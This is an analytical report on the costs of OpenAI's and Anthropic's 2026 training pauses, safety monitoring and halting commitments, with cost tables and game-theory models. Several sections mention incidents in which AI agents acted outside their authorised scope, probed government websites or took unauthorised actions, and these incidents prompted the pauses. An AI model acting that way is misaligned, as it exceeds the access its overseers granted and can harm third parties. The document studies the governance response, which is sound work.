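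OpenAI gave no figure for what its pause cost. The closest it came was saying that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which also covers the engineering work needed to meet those standards.

### Where OpenAI's chips went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how AI is changing the company's own research, provides the best evidence on redeployment. In the week after the 7 August restriction, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

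These percentages also show roughly how large the Astra work was. If *A* is the number of chips on Astra-class models before the restriction and *B* the number on all others, then:

0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

So *B* is about 2.9 times *A*, and Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Total use fell by only about 2%.

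An 85% redeployment rate is close to the top of the range in the earlier examples, and OpenAI achieved it within a week. But the figure probably overstates how well OpenAI reused the chips. Other work had shrunk after 20 July and may have been recovering anyway, so some of the rise may have been unrelated to the Astra chips. OpenAI claims only that the pattern is "consistent with substitution". The figure also counts only chips, not the value of the researchers' work, which may have fallen when they moved to other models.

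The figure doesn't cover the two-week pause either. OpenAI reports that computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July, because the shutdown affected nearly all such training at once. Researchers who lose access to one model can switch to another, but that doesn't help if no model in training can run code. OpenAI may have moved the chips to pretraining or to serving customers, but the post covers only reinforcement learning.

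Applied to the earlier cluster of 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour, the 85% rate gives the following capacity losses:

| Stop | All chips idle | 85% moved, work equally valuable | 85% moved, work half as valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | $66 million | $10 million | $38 million |
| 14 days | $84 million | $13 million | $48 million |
| 39 days | $234 million | $35 million | $135 million |

OpenAI has not published the number of chips it stopped, and the real number could be several times larger than the number assumed here. The 14-day and 39-day rows shouldn't be added, because the pause and the hold overlapped and may have involved some of the same chips.

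### OpenAI's autumn stop

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model acted outside its authorised scope. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the date that coverage at the time gave for the incident.

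NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a copy of a wire story, dates the incident to 2 September instead. A pause starting then would have lasted 29 days, which contradicts OpenAI's count. The date is probably a typo for 20 September.

Eleven days may overstate how long much of the work was paused. OpenAI had announced the wider pause by 25 September, hours after disclosing separate incidents involving American government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to those incidents, while OpenAI's later account links it to the research model. If OpenAI stopped one run on 20 September and everything else only around the 25th, most of the work stopped for about six days. The reports also don't give the date evaluations resumed.

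OpenAI set no end date when it announced this stop. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed. The stop turned out to be shorter than the two-week pause in summer.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, almost all customers and rivals would have thought the hold was still in place. Any business OpenAI lost because of the hold would have depended partly on how long people believed it lasted.

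The autumn stop may have cost more per day than the summer one because it also stopped internal use of the newest models. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day at customer prices, and the research staff got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A day of agent work is worth less than a day of a researcher's work, since more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human help. Staff could presumably also fall back on older models.

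### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, during the autumn pause, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

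This was a cancelled release, not a stopped training run. The model was nearly ready for customers, so its chips had already done most or all of their work on it and could be used for something else. OpenAI also keeps the model, which it could train further or study.

The loss is mainly the revenue that GPT-6.1 would have brought in. In the earlier example, a new model adds $5 billion a year to a developer's revenue. Cancelling that model and taking three months to replace it would lose the developer about $1.25 billion, compared with $190 million for a two-week delay. A minor update would probably add much less revenue, but the cancellation could still easily have cost OpenAI more than both of its training stops.

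### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic disclosed its own pauses at the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company had stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. It had also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks to add real-time monitoring and isolate the environments better. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some high-risk environments remained paused until they could be manually reviewed or better monitored.

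Anthropic's stop was probably narrower than OpenAI's. A training run draws tasks from many environments, so engineers can remove the risky ones and continue with the rest. The chips keep running, but the model gets less practice at certain tasks. Losing that practice could still matter if those tasks teach skills that customers pay for, such as working with software tools. Anthropic has not said what share of its training the higher-risk environments made up.

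Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused new features. Some pretraining researchers worked on safeguards too. Each team had to meet security targets before returning to its previous work.

Anthropic spends $1.2 million a year on an average employee, so the 150 engineers it moved to security work cost about $15 million a month. Anthropic would have paid them anyway, so its loss was the value of the features they would have built, minus the value of the security work. Much of this loss came before the pauses, and an estimate that counts all of it as a cost of the summer pause would be too high. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic began moving the engineers in April, three months before it disclosed the incidents.

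Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had seemed to take the opposite position. In mid-August, it said in a 186-page risk report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's pause and suggested that the two companies might release models on different schedules.

The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic could stop training in some environments without pausing a whole model. But given how long the pauses lasted, Anthropic may well have had environments switched off when it published the report. Treating OpenAI as the company that paused in August and Anthropic as the one that didn't would overlook that both had stopped some training.

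### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

The company's largest announced delay came later and affected a run that had not begun. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

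Anthropic's existing models remain available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Smaller-scale research also continues, though Amodei acknowledged that it would offset only part of the delay (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to security, alignment and monitoring. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that it was moving well over 100 more.

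Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, the delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China. At the recent rate, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index rises by about 1.6 points in six weeks, somewhat less than the margin by which a new leader typically beats the old one.

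Outsiders can't check the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The company's prospectus of 26 October is better evidence, since Anthropic had already told investors there about a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus also listed slower progress than competitors and lost revenue among the possible effects of safety measures, but it presented these as risks and did not measure them.

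In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from release between February and June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), makes the broader claim that the company has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead at many points. He has an interest in presenting the company as willing to make sacrifices. But the four-month delay was far longer than any of the training stops, so if his account is right, holding back the finished model was probably Anthropic's most expensive safety decision of the year.

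Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* compares this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends and attributes the difference to commercial pressure. If a new model makes research 10% faster, as in the earlier example, each 14-day wait sets research back about a day and a half, and a 90-day wait would set it back eight or nine days.

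### The stop, the safeguards and the investigation

A cost counts as a cost of stopping only if the developer would have avoided it by continuing to train. Much of what OpenAI spent in 2026 does not count, because it would have spent that money even if it had kept training.

Experts told Fortune in early August that OpenAI had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing to investigate the July incident. That equals between 16 hours and two and a half days of computing on the hypothetical 100,000-chip cluster. The estimate excludes the cost of staff and outside reviewers. It also predates much of a wider review, during which OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

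The new monitoring is likely to cost much more over time. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting its parameters. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra with tools, and all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It hasn't disclosed how much of its computing this covers. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

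If a cluster has a fixed number of chips and a share *m* of its original work needs monitoring, then:

share of capacity lost = 0.2*m* ÷ (1 + 0.2*m*)

| Share of work that needs monitoring | Capacity lost | Equivalent full stop each year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.8% | 17 days |
| 50% | 9.1% | 33 days |
| 100% | 16.7% | 61 days |

Even if only a quarter of a cluster's work needs monitoring, the developer loses more computing in a year than it would by idling the whole cluster for two weeks. Pretraining needs little or no such monitoring, so the share of OpenAI's work that needs it is probably well below 100%. The 20% is an average, and the actual figure varies widely between kinds of work.

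Monitoring can also cause new stops, in minutes instead of weeks. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The cost of this rule depends on how often alerts go off and how much work stops each time. If a false alert stopped the entire 100,000-chip run for two hours, it would cost $500,000, and 168 such stops would cost as much as two idle weeks. If staff could pause only the task that triggered the alert, the cost would be negligible. OpenAI has not published how many alerts go off or how much work each one interrupts.

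Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips running Astra-class reinforcement-learning experiments were testing the new safety and security measures. This computing can count as training time lost to the stop or as spending on safeguards, but counting it as both would inflate the total.

Safeguards can also reduce revenue after release. OpenAI warned that its extra checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and it initially limited the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI would have faced these costs even without a pause.

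### Before and after the pauses

The summer stop left no visible gap in OpenAI's releases, which suggests it did no serious damage. The company released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. The score on Epoch AI's index rose from 161 to 166, about twice the increase that the recent trend would predict over two months.

Astra's release is weak evidence that the stop was cheap, because OpenAI had already trained much of the model by July. The company also acknowledged delaying parts of Astra's development and release. On 7 August a White House official confirmed that OpenAI planned to delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had never published a release date. Six weeks is a reasonable upper limit, since the release came roughly six weeks after the July shutdown.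 In the earlier example, a six-week delay costs about $575 million in revenue if the next model arrives on schedule.

The larger effect may come later. OpenAI said the biggest runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, and Altman expected the pause to affect later releases. But GPT-6.1, the next version, never reached customers, so there was no release to compare with the old schedule.

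Revenue lost to a short pause would not be visible in a rounded annual figure either. By Todd's figures, OpenAI's revenue was growing by 4–5% every two weeks, so if the company had permanently lost 1% of customers' spending, about three days of growth would have replaced it.

Comparing OpenAI with its rivals is less helpful than usual because Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer. Customers who worried about safety had few obvious alternatives, since KTVU's timeline also includes incidents at Meta and Google. In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's autumn pause began. The model may have won some customers that OpenAI would otherwise have kept, but it would have competed for them even without the pause.

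Investment continued throughout the pauses. Around the time of the summer pause, OpenAI joined a project in Ohio to build about eight gigawatts of AI infrastructure, according to its policy newsletter, *pacing our model development*. Firms plan such projects over many years, so two weeks of lost training would hardly change the decision, though a company that expected frequent long stops might have hesitated.

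Anthropic's finances are also hard to interpret. The company disclosed its pretraining delay in the October prospectus and still raised $81 billion in November, in the largest stock-market listing on record. The delay evidently did not deter investors, though they might have paid more without it.

The company's shares then rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay. Investors had learned of the delay from the prospectus five weeks earlier, and Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking MSCI's global indexes had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors were rewarding the delay.

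## Whether developers keep a promise to halt when halting is expensive

The training stops of 2026 lasted days or weeks and probably cost little compared with the developers' revenue. A halting condition could require a much longer stop, and critics of voluntary safety policies doubt that a developer would keep its promise then.

### Why cost might erode the promise

A promise to halt usually comes years before the developer has a dangerous model, when making it requires almost no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what the developer will do later. But the promise can change the developer's behaviour long before anyone has to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, credits the original policy with pushing many teams to make the company's models harder to misuse than he thinks they would otherwise have been (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

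A developer that promises to halt faces the cost later, when it has a valuable model in training and rivals close behind. Economists call this problem time inconsistency: a plan that is best when announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the example of a government that wants no houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams to protect them. Once houses are there, protecting them is the better choice, and people build because they expect this.

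As a developer grows, it can more easily absorb some of these costs, such as writing off a half-finished run, but the cost of delay rises with its revenue.

The developer itself also designs the tests, runs them and decides whether the result meets the condition. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic admitted its old policy created a bad incentive. Declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it.

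Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets other people check the developer's judgement. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, and a separate trust can ask for outside reviews. These people can object, but the policy doesn't give them the power to stop a run.

Finally, the developer keeps the revenue from a finished model, but most of the harm that a halt would prevent might fall on people with no stake in the company, such as the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic that the model made possible. The developer could still lose out, because victims could sue it, customers could leave, and its staff could be among the people harmed. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, but for Anthropic that cap would matter only in an enormous disaster, because the company was worth around $1.3 trillion in late November, according to Scripps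 News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### The choice as an inequality

A self-interested developer halts if:

*C* < *p* × *F* + *T* + *s* × *H*

Here *C* is the cost of stopping, excluding money the developer has already spent on the run. *F* is the fine for continuing, and *p* is the chance of that fine. *T* is the loss of trust from breaking the promise, *H* is the expected harm from continuing, and *s* is the share of that harm that the developer bears.

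Suppose stopping costs $300 million and continuing carries a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society is better off if the developer stops. But if the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, its expected share is $100 million, and it continues unless the expected fine and the cost of lost trust total more than $200 million.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Even if a developer were certain to pay that fine, it would be far less than the $300 million cost of stopping. Under the EU AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. That fine alone would make stopping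 worthwhile if the developer saw at least a 20% chance of having to pay it.

| What the developer expects if it continues | Expected fine | Lost trust | Own share of harm | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certain SB 53 fine | $1 million | None | $100 million | $101 million | Continue |
| 10% chance of the maximum EU fine | $150 million | None | $100 million | $250 million | Continue |
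| The same, plus some lost business | $150 million | $100 million | $100 million | $350 million | Halt |

Regulators may fine a company far less than the law allows. Meta's €1.2 billion fine under EU data-protection law in 2023, then a record, was roughly a quarter of the maximum. If an AI developer expected a similar fraction, about $375 million, the fine alone would deter it from breaking its promise to halt only if the chance of being fined were at least 80%.

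Lost trust could easily cost a developer more than the fines. In the example, losing 0.6% of customers' spending for a year would cost $300 million in revenue. A fall of about 0.02% in the share price would take the same amount off the market value of a listed company worth $1.3 trillion. Nobody can predict how customers or investors would react, and some might prefer a developer that continues.

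The developer also makes its own estimate of *H*. If its staff put the chance of disaster at 0.1% instead of 1%, its share of the expected harm falls from $100 million to $10 million. They could sincerely believe the lower figure, since no test measures such probabilities well.

### Whether the law covers a broken halting condition

According to CalMatters, SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists failing to comply with that framework among the grounds for a penalty. A developer that put a halting condition in its framework and then ignored it could therefore face a fine.

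Developers can put their most demanding promises in a document other than their official framework under California's SB 53. OpenAI's official framework is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its better-known Preparedness Framework. The official framework rules out deploying a model whose risks exceed acceptable levels, but it has no fixed rule that a particular finding must stop a training run. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. If either company broke a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, California could not fine it for failing to follow its official framework.

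SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that publicly claimed to be following a rule it had broken could face a penalty for the false statement.

The EU AI Act sets no specific penalty for a company that breaks its own halting condition. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, or risks of large-scale harm, and the European Commission can fine those that fail to do so intentionally or through negligence. Companies that sign the act's voluntary code of practice also agree to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. Breaking that agreement could be evidence against a company, but the company largely decides which risks are acceptable. A 20% chance of the maximum fine therefore looks too high unless the breach were blatant.

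### Racing against a rival

The inequality treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that react to one another. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's safety level.

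A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the follower can overtake by choosing a level of safety lower than the leader's by slightly more than the leader's advantage. The leader can prevent this by limiting its own safety to:

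leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

In this model, the size of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be. If the lead is 0.3 and the follower fully minds losing (enmity 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the follower minds half as much (enmity 0.5), the leader can double its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

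Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger can grow with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more knowledge of each other's capabilities. But the race they describe ends with one winner, whereas AI developers have repeatedly lost and regained the lead and kept selling models in the meantime. A real developer can therefore recover from a pause more easily than a team in that race.

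A simpler game shows when two developers would pause. Suppose pausing costs each developer $100 million, and a developer that pauses alone also loses $200 million of business to the other. The danger arises if either developer continues, and its expected cost is the same for both. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| Outcome | Expected harm of $200 million to each | Expected harm of $400 million to each |
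|---|---|---|
| Both pause | −100 each | −100 each |
| One pauses alone | −500 for the one that pauses, 0 for the other | −700 for the one that pauses, −200 for the other |
| Both continue | −200 each | −400 each |

When the harm costs each developer $200 million, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both continue and lose $200 million each, although they would have lost only $100 million each if both had paused. When the harm costs each $400 million, they face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to continue if the other continues. The game changes from one to the other when the harm reaches $300 million, the full cost of pausing alone.

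Even in the assurance game, each developer needs to be more than 75% confident that the other will pause. A developer that pauses gains $100 million if the other also pauses and loses $300 million if the other continues.

If each run adds a separate danger, a developer would pause whenever the expected harm to itself from its own run exceeded $300 million, regardless of what its rival did. Karnofsky writes that he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he thinks it implausible that the rest of the industry would match a long slowdown by Anthropic.

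### Money already spent on the run

Psychologists have found that people often continue a failing project because they have already invested in it. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students played executives splitting research money between two divisions of a company. When a division did badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million of a new $20 million budget. Students in the other groups gave the corresponding division $8–10 million. Staw called this escalation of commitment.

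In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether a company should spend its last million research dollars on an aircraft, although a competitor already had a better one. 85% said yes when the project was 90% complete, compared with 17% when the company had spent nothing on it.

Companies have boards, budgets and accountants to correct such mistakes, but these don't always work. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput studied 132 California banks in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997). They found that banks acknowledged more of their bad loans after senior managers left, which suggests that the people who made the loans were slow to admit the losses.

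Unlike a failing aircraft project, a frontier training run may produce a very profitable model. If a $490 million run is 90% complete, another $49 million buys the finished model, so even a rational developer has more reason to continue near the end. Escalation of commitment would add to that reason, perhaps by making the people who planned the run more sceptical of an alarming test. There seems to be no direct evidence of such escalation at an AI developer, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra when it was nearly ready for release counts against it.

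### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic's promise to halt had an exception from the start, which Williams and Freund trace to a clause on an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception considerably, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

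Few people outside Anthropic seem to have read the promise as conditional. In the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Anthropic removed its promise to halt in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It gave several reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Its tests had become hard to interpret, because models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Longer studies took so much time that newer models were available before they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet the strictest security standards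 alone.

Anthropic also argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive, speaking to TIME, questioned making unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required protections in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or limiting the use of its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He argues that safety policies should aim for the most risk reduction for a given amount of "business pain", because people resist or game burdensome rules that achieve little.

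This roughly fits the cost argument. Anthropic made the promise when the thresholds were distant, and withdrew it when keeping it looked likely to mean years of delay. But the company's stated reason was lost influence over safety, not lost profit. Both reasons favour withdrawing the promise, so we can't tell from the decision which one mattered more. Karnofsky says the main purpose was to correct design flaws.

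Critics on LessWrong objected that a promise its maker can revise at any time is no commitment. One described the change as breaking a promise on which people had based career decisions. Another pointed to the money that Anthropic's leaders stood to make from its upcoming share sale. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi also treats the change as a question of trust, and notes that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

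Williams and Freund were negative at first but came to a more favourable view. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still saw a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously.

Anthropic kept two narrower commitments to delay. The first applies if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second applies if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Under the first, Anthropic would delay only while it believes it has a significant lead, as in the race model. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were two points apart on Epoch AI's index in September, so the first commitment may rarely apply.

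Anthropic may yet add a broader commitment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap treats the speed of research as a policy question separate from the safeguards on individual models.

### What developers allow themselves if rivals don't follow

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also left themselves room to respond to rivals. The table covers the versions of their policies published in 2025.

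| Policy | What rivals do | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Come close to causing a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a threshold, or nearly pass it, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements |
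| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | May not adopt all of its own |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Fall well behind, or adopt strong safeguards | Must delay if its own safeguards are inadequate |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Before adjusting its requirements, the company must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer, since it makes the company's adoption of its own framework depend partly on what others do.

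These clauses follow an idea that METR published in 2023. In the passage Karnofsky quotes, METR suggested that a developer should be able to continue if others were rushing ahead, but only after telling its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. The developer would lose a lot of trust by admitting this, which would discourage it from using the clause too readily. Karnofsky now thinks the wording was too strong, because tests rarely show clearly that a model is dangerous.

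A clause that depends on overall risk is easier to invoke, because a developer can argue that its own model adds little risk if a rival has already released a dangerous one. Williams and Freund warn that Anthropic's old clause encouraged the company to make this argument even when the added risk was large. OpenAI's clause leaves room for similar reasoning, although the company would have to make its argument in public.

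In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A developer deserves some suspicion when it rewrites a policy just as the policy starts to restrict what it can do, but the changes OpenAI described at the time, such as more monitoring and earlier safeguards, made its practices stricter.

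### Why developers stopped anyway in 2026

The strongest evidence against the cost argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training that year. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause, but it had kept the option open and says in its policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" even when no commitment applies. Developers may therefore stop training without a binding promise, although they may also break such promises.

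OpenAI came closer to honouring a halting condition. According to Axios, it restricted work on Astra, as its framework required, when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level of cyber capability. It didn't wait for conclusive evidence. But the 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the company kept working on Astra wherever its new security requirements were met. OpenAI could reasonably say that it had specified the safeguards, though a stricter reader might reply that the company both chose the requirements and decided when it had met them.

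These stops were also only a mild test of the promise to halt. A two-week stop on the hypothetical cluster, with most of the chips redeployed, would cost less than $50 million, compared with the $300 million in the inequality. Neither company has yet had to hold its most valuable model for many months.

Continuing had probably become more expensive too. Most of the stops followed incidents in which agents acted outside their authorised scope. Before July, a developer could treat such behaviour mainly as a possibility in a risk report. Afterwards, a developer that continued in the same way risked a second incident, which would be much harder to defend in court or explain to customers. In the inequality, an incident raises the expected harm, the chance of a penalty and the loss of trust.

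The evidence that regulators influence these decisions is weaker. When OpenAI slowed Astra, the US government was working on a process for evaluating models before release, and OpenAI voluntarily told officials about the delay. A company that wants lenient rules has an obvious reason to appear careful, but no public evidence shows that this changed OpenAI's decision.

Anthropic's share sale could have made the company either less or more likely to keep a promise to halt. Investors want new models, which makes stopping more expensive, but a company that tells them about a safety delay and then secretly skips it could face lawsuits as well as embarrassment. Anthropic's October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, but Amodei announced the six-week postponement of pretraining only after the company listed in November. By then Anthropic had public shareholders, so going back on the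 delay would have carried those risks. No incident had prompted the delay, which makes it the best example of a developer stopping before it had to.

The company also had its reputation to protect. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late November it faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates it had once counted as close allies. Losing their support could make hiring harder. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) quotes Amodei describing many recruits who joined because of a responsible practice Anthropic was known for.

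Some executives may care about people outside the company. A developer that counted all of the harm in the earlier example as its own would weigh $1 billion of harm against the $300 million cost of stopping, and would stop. According to Thezvi, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice, for reasons outsiders can't easily see.

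### Quieter ways to avoid a halt

A developer that finds a halt too expensive can avoid it without openly breaking its promise, by raising the threshold, testing less often or interpreting the condition narrowly. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews complaints that companies define their thresholds so loosely that reasonable people could disagree about whether a model has crossed one.

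Anthropic has changed several thresholds. In 2024 it turned one for autonomous capabilities into a "checkpoint", so that reaching it led to more tests and preparation instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Its next threshold for automated research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

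In July Anthropic revised this threshold again, so that it would not count as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall rate of progress constant. The company said it wanted to detect the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, which is a sensible aim. However, METR's uncertain October estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, 1.9 times, is very close to the doubling in the threshold. Although the estimate and the threshold don't measure exactly the same thing, nobody could say confidently from that estimate whether the company had crossed the threshold. This could matter a great deal, because Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only to models that cross it.

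Testing has also become less frequent. Anthropic originally had to test its models at least every three months. By its own account, it once finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to rush. Better tests may well justify the longer interval, but a dangerous capability could now go unnoticed for twice as long.

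A developer can also make a difficult standard easier to meet by reading it narrowly. In May 2025, the month Anthropic activated its stronger security standard, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only those working for a state. The company argued that the relevant dangers didn't depend on such employees stealing a model. Karnofsky recalls that staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and thinks the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available.

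Developers have sometimes read their rules strictly instead. Anthropic activated that same standard without proof that the risk was high, because it could no longer show that the risk was low. OpenAI also describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Anthropic's decision led to extra safeguards at what the company considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI's decision on Astra is more impressive because it delayed a major model.

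Outsiders can trace Anthropic's changes because the company publishes a log of them. A developer that chose an easier test, or put off an awkward one until after a release, might leave no public record.

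## What one developer can do to make stopping cheaper

Before a run begins, a developer can do most of the work needed to make a halt cheaper. The examples here use the earlier cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs $6 million a day at $2.50 per chip-hour, so a 100-day run costs $600 million.

### Testing while the run continues

Safety policies typically call for tests during training as well as before and after release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The developer can save a checkpoint and run the mid-training tests on other machines while the cluster keeps training.

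Suppose each test takes five days on 2,000 chips. If the developer stops the run instead, it either leaves the cluster idle or moves 70% of the capacity to equally valuable work after a three-day changeover.

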